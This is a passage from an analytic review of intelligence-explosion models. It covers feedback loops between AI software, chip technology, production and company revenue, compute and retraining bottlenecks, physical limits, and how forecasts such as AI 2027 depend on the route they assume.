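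The same mathematics applies to companies that learn from one another. Burtsev shows that a group of companies can sustain an acceleration even if none could alone, provided improvements spread easily enough between them.

### The innovation-network model

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend this reasoning to a whole economy. Their model has several research sectors, including software and computing hardware, and a sector that produces ordinary goods and services. AI does some share of the tasks in each. Two kinds of feedback connect the sectors:

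- Technological feedback runs from one research sector to another, as when better chips speed up software research.
- Economic feedback runs through output. AI workers produce more goods, and part of the extra income pays for research and for chips that run more AI workers.

An ordinary economy lacks most of this second loop. Investment can't increase the number of human workers, so each additional machine adds less output than the last. But chips that run AI workers add labour as well as equipment.

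Growth becomes explosive if the two kinds of feedback together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. When the feedbacks are written as a matrix, its largest eigenvalue must again exceed 1. Roughly, every dollar the economy spends on running AI must eventually produce more than a dollar of output.

Checking the condition takes three kinds of data: the share of national income that goes to labour, the returns to research in each sector, and the share of tasks that AI does in each. Davidson and colleagues take the returns from the studies by Bloom and colleagues and by Ho and colleagues. Their main results, which Davidson, Halperin and colleagues summarise in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, are surprisingly strong:

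- If AI does the same share of tasks in every sector, explosive growth requires only 13 percent.
- About 8 percent is enough to double the economy's long-run growth rate.
- Automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating a task in producing goods, because returns to hardware research have been so high.
- If AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks elsewhere, the simulation reaches a singularity, the point where growth becomes infinite, within six years.

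In the last result, the economy looks mostly familiar at the start, with people still doing 95 percent of the work outside software research. The result also shows that the loop could keep accelerating with r for software slightly below 1, since small contributions from hardware and investment might be enough to sustain it.

The six-year figure is an illustration, though. Davidson and colleagues note that growth may take many decades to become infinite if the feedback only just crosses the model's threshold.

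### Weak links

The six-year simulation and the 13 percent threshold both leave out bottlenecks by assuming that the elasticity of substitution σ between tasks is 1, which means the tasks AI can't do put no ceiling on output. If σ is below 1, each extra AI worker adds less as their number grows, and all the links that depend on AI workers weaken. Davidson and colleagues think these bottlenecks are important. They find that growth can still explode, but only if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough to offset the weakening.

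Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, doubt that this feedback will happen quickly. They set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. If AI then became infinitely productive at half of all paid work, which accounts for a third of GDP, total output would rise by less than 20 percent. With σ at 0.75, output would rise to 3.4 times its original level, and with σ at 1, it would rise without limit.

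Jones and Tonetti's simulation includes both kinds of feedback. Output funds research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks in production and research. Φ measures the combined strength of the feedback and, like the largest eigenvalue, has a threshold of 1. They run the simulation at two speeds, using the historical rates at which machines have pulled ahead of people on individual tasks.

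| Machines improve as they have in | Yearly gain on people | Φ | Economic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| American private business | 3.6% | 0.95 | Rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075 |
| The computer industry | 9.5% | 2.06 | Nears 10% a year by 2040 and becomes infinite by about 2060 |

Even the second case avoids an explosion if people must always do some essential tasks.

History gives some support to a σ below 1. On Jones and Tonetti's estimates, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. If σ were 1 and all tasks counted equally, the share of income going to the owners of machines and other capital would have risen as much, but it rose only from 35 to 42 percent. Growth didn't explode either, which makes it hard to take the 13 percent threshold literally. The weak point is the measure of automation, because Jones and Tonetti asked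 ChatGPT to list typical tasks and estimate how far each had been automated in different years, a step they themselves call "heroic".

Bottlenecks in the whole economy may also be a poor guide to bottlenecks in AI companies. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people will probably keep for decades include teaching kindergarten and helping a confused dementia patient through the night. Such work limits GDP, but it doesn't limit how many experiments an AI company can run. The simulation can't represent this difference, because it uses the same mix of tasks for research as for everything else and devotes fixed shares of output to research and investment. In an actual explosion, AI research would probably be automated well before kindergarten teaching, and its share of investment would rise.

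### One company's revenue

Economic feedback can also work inside one company, long before it affects GDP. Cunningham and colleagues note that "output" in their version of the model can mean an AI company's revenue. A better AI model brings in more customers, and the company spends the money on chips to help build the next one.

This smaller loop is much easier to see in current data. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled every year. But in a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

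In the company version, acceleration sustains itself if the strengths of three channels add up to more than 1:

1. Better AI improves software, which improves AI.
2. Better AI raises revenue, which buys training compute or data, which improves AI even if the software stays the same.
3. Better AI raises revenue, which buys compute for experiments and AI researchers, who improve software.

Cunningham and colleagues have not yet estimated the sum, but they estimate that research effort rises 9 percent per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That gives the first channel a strength of roughly 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6, so the other two must supply about 0.4 for the sum to reach 1.

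Let *b* be the proportional rise in revenue from one extra point. If training compute improves AI as much as software efficiency does, the second channel is 6.5*b*. If compute also makes up two thirds of research spending and the return to research is 1, the third channel is two thirds as large, or 4.3*b*. Their sum is 10.8*b*, which exceeds 0.4 if each point raises revenue by about 4 percent.

Recent growth has been faster than that. The 16-point gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8 took at most 19 months. Over that time, revenue that triples every year would rise by up to 11 percent per point. The company loop would pass the test even if better models caused only half of that increase.

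This is probably too optimistic, for three reasons. The figure of 9 percent for research effort is likely too high. AI companies get most of their budgets from investors, whose willingness to pay may change suddenly. And the calculation assumes chip prices stay the same however many chips the company buys. One company can outbid others without moving the price much, but if every AI company tries to triple its purchases, they can't get more chips than the factories make. The extra revenue then mostly raises prices until chip production catches up.

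### Delays

Larger investments take longer to turn into computing power. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a company needs about half a year to buy tens of thousands of chips, and one to two years to build a data centre if it wants more. Substantially expanding an existing chip factory takes about two years, and building a new one takes four to five. Each tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds roughly a year to the lead time. By Epoch AI's estimate, these longer lead times would delay the first trillion-dollar stock of AI chips from around 2030 to around 2035.

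Investors lengthen the delay because they want to see returns from one step before they fund the next. A model that ignores this waiting can produce strange results. *GATE* (2025), in which economic growth feeds back into AI investment, implies that the world should invest $25 trillion in AI immediately, which Epoch AI considers dubious.

In Burtsev's model, delay limits how fast an acceleration can go, not whether it sustains itself. Suppose each pass through a loop multiplies the effect of an improvement by 1.5. If a pass takes six months, the effect can grow at most 2.25-fold in a year. If it takes four and a half years, as with a new chip factory, the limit is about 9 percent a year. Loops that depend on new factories could therefore be strong enough for an explosion and still add little in the first few years. AI could shorten the delays by speeding up construction, but Epoch AI doesn't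 expect this to prevent a slowdown.

People can also cut the economic links deliberately. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition got at least 20 American data centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026. They add that if AI progress still depends on more compute, even small obstacles to releasing models would reduce revenue and slow the next round of investment.

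### Does a compute bottleneck prevent an explosion or delay it?

A compute bottleneck limits the speed of research, but that limit rises with the compute available for experiments. Suppose unlimited AI labour could make research at most four times as fast with today's chips. If experimental compute then grew 2.5-fold a year, the limit would be 10 times today's speed after one year and 25 times after two.

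For progress to keep accelerating, the supply of compute has to accelerate too, because ideas get harder to find and steady growth in compute is not enough to make up for that. This could happen if AI designs better chips, builds factories or earns enough money to expand them. If these effects are strong, a shortage of compute only delays the explosion, as the hardware-limited account holds, but if they are weak, the shortage prevents it.

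In Burtsev's simulations, the length of the hardware delay depends on spare compute. In one scenario, self-amplifying software progress leads first to broadly human-level AI and later to superintelligence. If a company has eight times the compute needed for human-level AI, hardware causes no delay. With twice the compute needed, superintelligence arrives later, and with three quarters of it, both milestones do. But the simulations assume that scarce compute limits only which systems a company can run. If research also needs it, the shortage would weaken the software loop too.

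These links make the three accounts harder to test. A surge in software progress followed by a slowdown might be only the first stage of the bumpy path. Continued acceleration wouldn't prove that software alone was enough, because companies would have been adding chips the whole time.

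## How fast and how far could each route go?

An intelligence explosion could be very fast but stop after a few months, or be slower but continue for decades. Its top speed depends largely on how quickly AI can complete each round of improvement. How far it can go depends on how much today's software and hardware can improve before they reach physical limits.

### Why the length of a round matters

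Two hypothetical AI projects both start at a capability level of 100. In the first, each round of improvement adds 10 points. The first round takes a year, and each later round takes half as long as the one before. In the second, every round takes three months and doubles capability.

| Time since the start | Shrinking rounds, 10 points each | Three-month rounds, each a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 110 | 1,600 |
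| 1½ years | 120 | 6,400 |
| 1¾ years | 130 | 12,800 |
| 2 years | Infinite | 25,600 |

The first project reaches infinity because it fits infinitely many rounds into two years, whereas the second fits only eight.

Ord proves that the gains must also add up to infinity, and that enormous gains per generation can't make up for generation times that shrink too slowly. The roboticist Hans Moravec found that speed need not double with each generation. If the tenth generation of machines works 100 times as fast as the first, the twentieth 400 times as fast, and so on, generation times still shrink quickly enough.

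We can infer little about a project's speed from whether its growth reaches infinity, though. One second before the two years are up, the first project would have reached only 350, far behind the second project. Nearly all of its growth would happen in that last second, and no physical process could grow that fast.

Some measures could reach infinity without anything dramatic happening. METR's time horizon would be infinite for an AI that never failed at the kinds of computer task METR tests, but Ord points out that such an AI might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

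### From human speed to machine speed

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can redesign its own scaffolding in seconds, but if the underlying model never changes, the improvements probably soon run out. Better training methods take months to pay off, and some chip-making technologies take decades. Ord therefore expects an explosion to go through several phases:

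1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so the growth rate rises.
3. The rounds reach their minimum length. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
4. The remaining improvements run out, and capability levels off.

Suppose each round improves capability by 30 percent, and AI shortens the rounds from a year to a month. Capability then grows about 23-fold a year (1.3¹²) instead of 1.3-fold. The growth rate rises only while the rounds are getting shorter.

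The third phase depends on how the gain per round changes. Ord considers a constant percentage gain plausible. If each round instead added a constant amount, growth would become linear. If the percentage kept rising, growth would continue to accelerate even with rounds of fixed length.

An explosion could still be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast and the pace never rose again, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace. A company six months behind the leader would trail by five years of such progress. Ord expects AI development to speed up more than safety research or society's ability to respond. Bigger jumps between models would also give people fewer chances to learn from the problems that moderately powerful systems cause.

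### Would retraining slow the software loop?

Training runs are the most obvious limit on generation time in the software loop. If each run takes three months and has to finish before the next begins, a company can train at most four generations a year. Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how much such delays would slow progress.

Epoch AI estimates that training runs for leading language models have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and will reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027. A longer run gets more computation out of the same chips, which is worthwhile when methods improve slowly.

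During an intelligence explosion, companies would have good reason to shorten training runs, because a model could be out of date before it finished training. Cutting a run from 90 days to 30 on the same chips reduces its compute by two thirds. If software efficiency were doubling every month, better methods would make up for the loss in about seven weeks.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much the need to shorten training runs would slow acceleration. It starts from a rough guess that, without retraining, software efficiency has to double five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, the company also has to halve the length of its training runs, which it can do by using one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model in half the time. That makes six doublings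 instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20 percent longer. Retraining matters more if the explosion would otherwise be very rapid. If one doubling were enough to double the pace without retraining, two would be needed with it.

A spreadsheet model in the same note gives much longer delays. The table shows how many months software takes to become infinite in the model. Progress also starts faster in the lower rows.

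| Doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run lasts 30 days | First run lasts 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The delays differ because the spreadsheet assumes that full automation arrives suddenly, while training runs are still long. The 20 percent figure assumes that companies gradually shorten their runs as progress speeds up. Neither assumption fits recent history well, because automation has been gradual and runs have been getting longer. The spreadsheet also makes one optimistic assumption, that a company can keep training the same system instead of starting from scratch.

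Companies can avoid some of the delay by improving a model they have already trained, through fine-tuning, better scaffolding and more efficient ways of running it. Forethought considers an explosion lasting less than ten months unlikely unless such improvements are large or training runs have already become much shorter. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much these workarounds can achieve.

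There is also a physical minimum, because each step of training depends on the one before. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) gives a formula for the shortest possible run with unlimited chips:

minimum time = 4 × L × t × (D/b)

- **L** is the number of layers in the model. Each layer needs at least four matrix multiplications, one after another, for every training step.
- **t** is the shortest time that one of these multiplications can take.
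- **D** is the amount of training data, and **b** is the amount the model processes in one step.

Suppose a model has 100 layers, each multiplication takes 10 millionths of a second, and the model learns from 20 trillion tokens in steps of 10 million. It needs 2 million steps of at least 0.004 seconds each, so training takes at least about two and a quarter hours. Finishing that quickly instead of in three months would take roughly a thousand times as many chips, so at this scale the number of chips limits training speed long before the minimum time does. The minimum rises as models and their training data grow.

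### How many researchers can work at once?

Shorter rounds would also require researchers to find improvements faster, and adding more researchers may eventually stop helping. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) examines what sets that limit.

Besides waiting for experiments to finish, a million AI researchers would have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine what they found. Trammell calls the tools and methods that make this possible *parallelization technology*. At any given time, this technology limits how much research effort can be useful.

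AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people because they can share code and experiment records instantly, and a new copy needs no training before it joins a project. Trammell expects this to raise the ceiling a lot when AI takes over from people, but the workforce could later outgrow that ceiling too.

A small change to the Jones equation shows how fast the ceiling has to rise. Let *q* be the number of times the ceiling doubles each time better software doubles the AI workforce. If the ceiling limits progress, effective research grows in proportion to A^q instead of A, and progress accelerates only if q × r is above 1. There are three main possibilities:

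- If q is at least 1, the ceiling keeps up with the workforce and the usual condition, r above 1, still applies.
- If q is between 1/r and 1, progress accelerates more slowly than the workforce alone would suggest.
- If q is 1/r or less, automation may raise the pace of progress, but the pace doesn't keep rising.

If r is 1.2, the middle estimate of Davidson and Houlden, q has to be above 0.83, which leaves little room for coordination to fall behind. Nobody has measured q. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger teams of agents the same problem, such as speeding up the training of a small language model, and measuring how much progress each team makes in a fixed time. Researchers could then test how much the number of useful agents rises with better coordination tools.

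The ceiling matters less if AI researchers become better instead of more numerous. Trammell notes that they could develop better judgement about what to try, or differ from one another more than people do. Copies of the same model now tend to share the same biases, which makes a large team of them less useful than its size suggests.

Jaffe and Sherburn use a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, to estimate the effect of better research judgement alone. Each doubling of research speed arrived sooner than the last in 51 percent of simulations with one forecaster's original settings, and in 88 percent with the faster improvement measured in *TasteVal*. The 88 percent is too high if the kinds of judgement that *TasteVal* doesn't measure, such as choosing which problems to work on, improve more slowly than those it does.

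### How far could software improve?

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, estimate that better software could raise effective compute by about 13 orders of magnitude. They use the human brain as a reference point:

1. A person's learning over a lifetime takes the equivalent of about 10²⁴ operations.
2. They assumed that training GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet built, would take 10²⁹ operations.
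3. If each of those operations were as useful as one in the brain, GPT-6 would be five orders of magnitude less efficient at learning than a person.
4. Better data and better learning methods could improve on the brain by another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude.
5. The total is 9 to 17, with a midpoint of 13.

The fourth step is the weakest. Davidson and Houlden list the improvements behind a similar estimate, with a guess for each:

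| Possible improvement on human learning | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Training on much more data for the size of the brain | 10–100,000 times |
| Spending more of the training on relevant material | 3–10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3–300 times |
| Escaping the brain's physical constraints | 3–100 times |
| Combining the best features of different people's brains | 3–10 times |
| A better learning algorithm than evolution found | 3–30 times |
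| Better coordination between copies | 3–10 times |

The product of these gains is between about 7,000 and 90 trillion. Davidson and Houlden found the upper end implausibly high and suspected they had counted some gains twice, so they cut it from 14 orders of magnitude to 10.

The first row accounts for much of the uncertainty. It comes from applying the Chinchilla study's rule for language models, about 20 pieces of data per parameter, to a brain with around 10¹⁴ synapses. A person who takes in one piece of data per second for 30 years gets only about a two-millionth of the amount given by the rule. But nobody knows whether the rule applies to brains, or whether a second of seeing, hearing and moving should count as a single piece of data.

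The second step is also out of date. GPT-6 now exists, but the largest training runs use about 10²⁶ operations, a thousandth of the assumed figure. If an AI trained with 10²⁶ operations could match human experts, its training would be only two orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning, and the midpoint would fall from 13 to 10. The first fully automated researchers therefore have less room to improve by software alone if training them takes less compute.

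Even 10 orders of magnitude would be far more than anyone has achieved. Ho and colleagues estimate a 22,000-fold gain for language models between 2012 and 2023, which is a little over four orders of magnitude. The limits could be much further away, but past progress gives no direct evidence that researchers can reach them.

### How far could hardware go?

The estimate for chip technology is based on Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. At room temperature, this allows about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule. Davidson and colleagues assume that one arithmetic operation on 8-bit numbers erases about 10 bits, so a chip could do at most 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Current chips do about 10¹³. The gap is about 6.5 orders of magnitude, which Davidson and colleagues round down to 6.

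Only about two of those six orders of magnitude look achievable with current types of chips. The other four would need a new technology, and we can't infer from the physical limit whether engineers could build it. However, Landauer's principle applies only to computations that erase information, so reversible computing, which avoids erasure, could in theory go beyond the limit.

Davidson and colleagues measure the room for chip production by the electricity available to run the chips:

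1. AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity when they made the estimate.
2. That share could rise about 100-fold, to between 10 and 30 percent.
3. Solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the present economy captures.
4. Together these give a factor of 300,000, or about five orders of magnitude.

Capturing all the sun's energy in space would add another nine orders of magnitude. The estimate for the second step now looks too generous. If AI data centres draw tens of gigawatts, they already use around 1 percent of the world's electricity, so their share could rise only 10- to 30-fold before reaching the same range. The third step is far more demanding because it requires an energy industry thousands of times larger than today's.

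| Explosion | Loops included | Room to grow (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Software | 13 |
| AI-technology | Software and chip technology | 19 |
| Full-stack, on Earth | Software, chip technology and chip production | 24 |
| Full-stack, with all the sun's energy | The same three | 33 |

The slowest loop therefore allows much more growth, but that growth takes time. Multiplying chip production by 300,000 takes about 18 doublings. That would take 18 years at one doubling a year, which is close to Binder's estimate for an automated economy, or six years at his fastest rate of one doubling every four months. Long lead times for new chip factories would probably slow the early doublings.

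Effective compute may also stop being useful before it stops growing. Ord notes that even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world and couldn't predict chaotic systems far ahead. AI might lack good training data in some fields, however efficiently it learned from the data it had. An explosion could end at a different level in each field, well short of the physical limits.

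### Simulating a software explosion

Davidson and Houlden simulate how fast and how far progress could go after AI takes over all AI research. They assume that a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. They also assume that the stock of chips stays fixed and that nobody pauses the work for safety checks or legal review.

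Each simulation draws four inputs at random from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits, in years of AI progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Times the pace doubles when the AI workforce doubles, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The calculation then goes as follows:

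1. Software has recently doubled every three months, by their estimate. Dividing this by the initial speed-up gives the first doubling time, which is about 11 days for a speed-up of 8.
2. Each later doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before.
3. r falls steadily to zero at the limit, where progress stops.
4. Two years of software progress count as one year of AI progress, because they assume that software and compute have each contributed half of recent gains.

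More than three years of progress occurred within one year in 57 percent of simulations, and more than ten years of progress in 18 percent. Davidson and Houlden round these to 60 and 20 percent and advise against trusting more than one significant figure. For comparison, the first version of ChatGPT came three years after GPT-2.

The initial speed-up largely determines these odds. To make three years of AI progress in one year, software must improve six times as fast as before. To make ten years of progress in one year, it must improve 20 times as fast. The last column of the next table shows the odds if the pace stayed constant after the initial jump and software never reached its limits.

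| AI progress | Time taken | Odds in the simulations | Odds from the initial speed-up alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years | 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years | 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years | 4 months | 12% | 0% |

Over a full year, the feedback loop hardly changes the odds, because progress speeds up in some simulations and slows down or reaches its limits in others. It matters much more for short bursts, because ten years of progress in four months would require software to improve 60 times as fast as before, and the highest initial speed-up is 32.

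The headline figures therefore depend heavily on how much a sudden 900-fold increase in labour would speed up research with a fixed number of chips. Davidson and Houlden compared several estimates. Five AI researchers gave answers that imply a 10-fold speed-up in software progress when asked about the total, and a 28-fold speed-up when asked about each source of improvement separately. Other researchers thought that having a tenth of the compute would make them 40 percent slower, which implies a 21-fold speed-up. A simple economic model gives a 15-fold speed-up. Davidson and Houlden chose a cautious central estimate of 8, partly because weaker AI systems may already have found many of the easy improvements.

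These estimates could all be too high if experiments are a serious bottleneck. The simulation sets the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute at 1, which puts no ceiling on the gains from extra labour. With an elasticity of 0.67 and equal weights, research could speed up at most fourfold unless better software also reduced the compute each experiment needs. A fourfold speed-up is less than the sixfold one needed for three years of progress in one year.

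Davidson and Houlden also tried two more realistic versions of the model. The first added retraining time, which left the odds almost unchanged, at 57 percent for three years of progress in one year and 19 percent for ten. In the second, AI speeds up research gradually before full automation. This raised the odds of ten years' progress in one year to 32 percent, presumably because it starts with higher returns to research and more room for improvement.

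If progress did continue that far, a company that started with 30,000 expert-level AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, could end up with 30 million far more capable ones thinking 120 times as fast. This estimate, which Davidson and Houlden take from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, assumes a million-fold increase in effective compute, or about six years of progress.

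Thirty years of AI progress in one year looks out of reach without a major change in how AI works. Effective compute has recently grown by about one order of magnitude a year, so thirty years of progress at that pace would take 30 orders of magnitude. That is more than the 24 that Davidson and colleagues estimate for all three feedback loops on Earth.

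## How do forecasts change with the route?

Several prominent forecasts put the automation of AI research at around 2028. Chan and colleagues extrapolate recent trends and find that by mid-2028 AI could complete research projects lasting several months. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) in July that full automation was as likely as not by the end of 2028. Cunningham and colleagues cite Jack Clark of Anthropic, who gives a 60 percent chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor by then. Forecasts of what happens next range from months to decades, largely because forecasters assume different routes.

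### One date, three paths

Suppose AI takes over all AI research at the end of 2028. Suppose also that software and compute have each supplied half of recent progress, that a shortage of compute for experiments limits software progress to four times its recent pace, and that companies keep adding chips at the old rate. Total progress then runs at 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5 times the recent pace, so five years' worth of progress takes two years.

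This result doesn't depend much on the even split. If software's share is anywhere in Tadepalli's range of 31 to 71 percent, total progress runs at 1.9 to 3.1 times the recent pace.

A multiple of 2.5 has a large effect because it applies to growth that is already very fast. In the figures Cunningham and colleagues use, software efficiency triples each year and training compute grows about 4.5-fold, so effective compute grows about 13.5-fold. If software efficiency tripled four times a year instead of once, it would rise 81-fold a year, and effective compute would grow about 365-fold.

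The case also reconciles two forecasts that seem to conflict. In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) how likely it was that growth in effective compute would speed up threefold by 2029. The median expert said 20 percent and the median superforecaster said 8 percent. Those odds are compatible with Clark's 60 percent, because AI could do all the research and still speed up progress less than threefold.

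On a software-only path, progress keeps accelerating after the fourfold jump. If software's pace then doubles every year, total progress runs at 4.5 times the recent pace in the second year and 8.5 times in the third. But on Davidson and Houlden's middle estimate, software can supply only about 11 more years of AI progress before it reaches its limits, and this path would use them up seven or eight months into the third year.

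On a hardware-limited path, little changes for several years after the jump, because new chip factories take that long to build. Chip output might then double every four months, the fastest rate Binder calculates for an automated economy. Computing power would grow 8-fold a year instead of the recent 2.5-fold, which is 2.27 times as many doublings a year. With software advancing at four times its old pace, and software and computing power each counting for half, total progress would run at 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2.27 = 3.1 times the recent pace, before counting any improvement in chip design. If the extra chips allowed enough experiments for software to advance at eight times its old pace, total progress would run at 5.1 times the recent pace.

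| Path | First year | Second year | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software-only | 2.5 | 4.5 | 8.5 in the third year, until software nears its limits |
| Compute-bottlenecked | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 at most |
| Hardware-limited | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.1 to 5.1, once robots build chip factories |

In this example, the three paths are identical for a year. The compute-bottlenecked figure is a maximum, because progress would slow if the difficulty of finding ideas grew faster than companies added chips.

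### AI 2027 and its revisions

AI 2027 (April 2025) follows the software-only path first. In its scenario, AI reaches superhuman coding ability in 2027 and superintelligence in 2028. Co-author Eli Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that superintelligence here means AI much better than the best people at every cognitive task, and that it arrives about a year after automated coding. An industrial explosion, in which robots build more robots, also begins in 2028. The chip loops therefore play almost no part in creating superintelligence, but they greatly increase what it can do.

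AI 2027 depicts events happening sooner than some of its writers expected. Kokotajlo's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2027 when they started writing and 2028 when they published. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030.

The group has since replaced the forecasting model behind the scenario. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, mainly because it includes a smaller AI speedup to research before then. The forecasts later moved partway back. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" went from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

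The latest update, from August 2026, relies mainly on *uplift*, the number of times faster engineers work with AI than without it. Kokotajlo's estimates can be combined in a few lines:

1. Uplift is now about 2, so AI adds 1 to the engineers' original speed of 1.
2. The added part doubles every five months.
3. An automated coder corresponds to an uplift of about 20, so the added part has to reach 19.
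4. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives May 2028.

The AI Futures Project got similar dates by extrapolating AI companies' revenue and METR's time horizon. It also estimates that AI has progressed at 70 to 90 percent of the pace in the original scenario. At 75 percent of that pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

The three methods agree, which is mildly reassuring, but the same people chose the inputs for all of them. The time-horizon method is particularly fragile. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that one parameter, which sets whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier, can move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's model leaves out that parameter and reaches almost complete automation of AI R&D in about 2032. It doesn't predict how fast progress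 would be afterwards.

### From automated coding to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project's model includes much of the compute-bottlenecked account. Once AI does all of a company's coding, further improvements in coding matter less and less because the company runs short of compute for experiments. The fastest explosions in the model come from better *research taste*, the ability to choose experiments and learn from their results. If AI's taste improves faster than good ideas get harder to find, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last, even with no extra chips. Otherwise the explosion fizzles out, and superintelligence has to wait for more compute.

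A single model can therefore produce a software explosion lasting months or a slow climb that depends on hardware. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30 percent chance that superintelligence would follow an automated coder within a year and a 60 percent chance that it would do so within three. In the AXRP interview, Lifland's median was two years, with a one-in-five chance that it would take more than about ten. If the automated coder arrives in mid-2028, the interview figures imply a median arrival of superintelligence in 2030 and a one-in-five chance that it arrives after about 2038. The AI Futures Project's latest scenario, *AI 2040*, also has superintelligence arriving in 2030 if governments do nothing to delay it.

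The gap between two median dates can be a misleading estimate of the time between the events. Before the revision in April, Lifland's median was 2032 for an automated coder and about 2035 for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but his median for the time between the two was only about 1.25 years. These figures differ because both stages could take much longer than expected. For example, if two stages are each equally likely to take one, two or six years, the median for each is two years, but the median for both together is seven. The median dates are then five years apart, although the second stage will probably take two years or less.

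In August the group began simulating the leading company's training runs, which made very fast explosions less likely. The model still leaves out AI's effect on chip design and production, so the forecasters adjust for it by hand. Brendan Halstead, who joined Kokotajlo and Lifland for the update, capped the time from an automated coder to expert-level AI at two, five or ten years, chosen at random, but set no cap in a quarter of cases. Halstead also set a six-month minimum in a quarter of the simulations, to allow for delays the model might have missed.

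These adjustments suggest that the software loop determines the chance of an explosion within a year or so, while the hardware loops mostly reduce the chance of a wait longer than five years. All the August forecasts assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it.

### Why other forecasters expect a longer wait

Epoch AI's GATE model includes software, hardware and the investment that pays for both. With its median settings, it predicts AGI in 2034, according to the AI Futures Project. GATE estimates how much training compute AGI needs by comparison with the human brain, and assumes that AI takes over research one task at a time. Davidson's earlier model used the same approach and originally predicted AGI in 2040. Compute and algorithms then grew faster than expected, and with newer data the model predicts AGI in the late 2020s or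 early 2030s. GATE's forecast could be out of date for the same reason.

Ege Erdil expects a much longer wait in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Epoch AI, 2025), with all remote work automated in about 20 years. Erdil rejects a software-only explosion because research needs compute and data as well as thinking, so progress depends on a long expansion of hardware and of AI's use in the economy. AI has taken over coding quickly since the essay was published, which counts against a slow start. This is weaker evidence about Erdil's main claim that automating research would not be enough to automate everything else.

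Ord's doubts are mostly about ideas. In July 2026, Ord told Wiblin (2026) on the 80,000 Hours podcast that an intelligence explosion was credible but unlikely, and gave 2038 as a median date for transformative AI. Ord sets a high bar for this term. The AI must be capable of taking over the world, and science and technology must be advancing at least twice as fast as before.

Ord's forecast depends heavily on whether AI progress is mainly "hill climbing", making small changes and keeping the ones that help. If it is, growth could be explosive, and Ord doesn't rule out transformative AI within nine months. But progress might depend on rare ideas like connectionism, the approach that led to today's neural networks, and Ord thinks AI hasn't yet shown that it can produce them. More chips wouldn't solve that problem directly, so Ord's doubt applies to the hardware-limited account as well as the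 software-only one.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan give no date. They take the automation of AI research seriously and expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think changes in people and organisations will determine how fast AI affects the world. On this view, even a correct forecast of a software explosion would be a poor guide to when the economy changes.

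| Forecast | Date or speed | Main assumption | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | Superhuman coding in 2027, superintelligence in 2028 | Software alone is enough | A new model in December 2025 put automated coding 3–5 years later |
| Kokotajlo | Full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 | Coding uplift keeps growing exponentially | Median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April 2026 |
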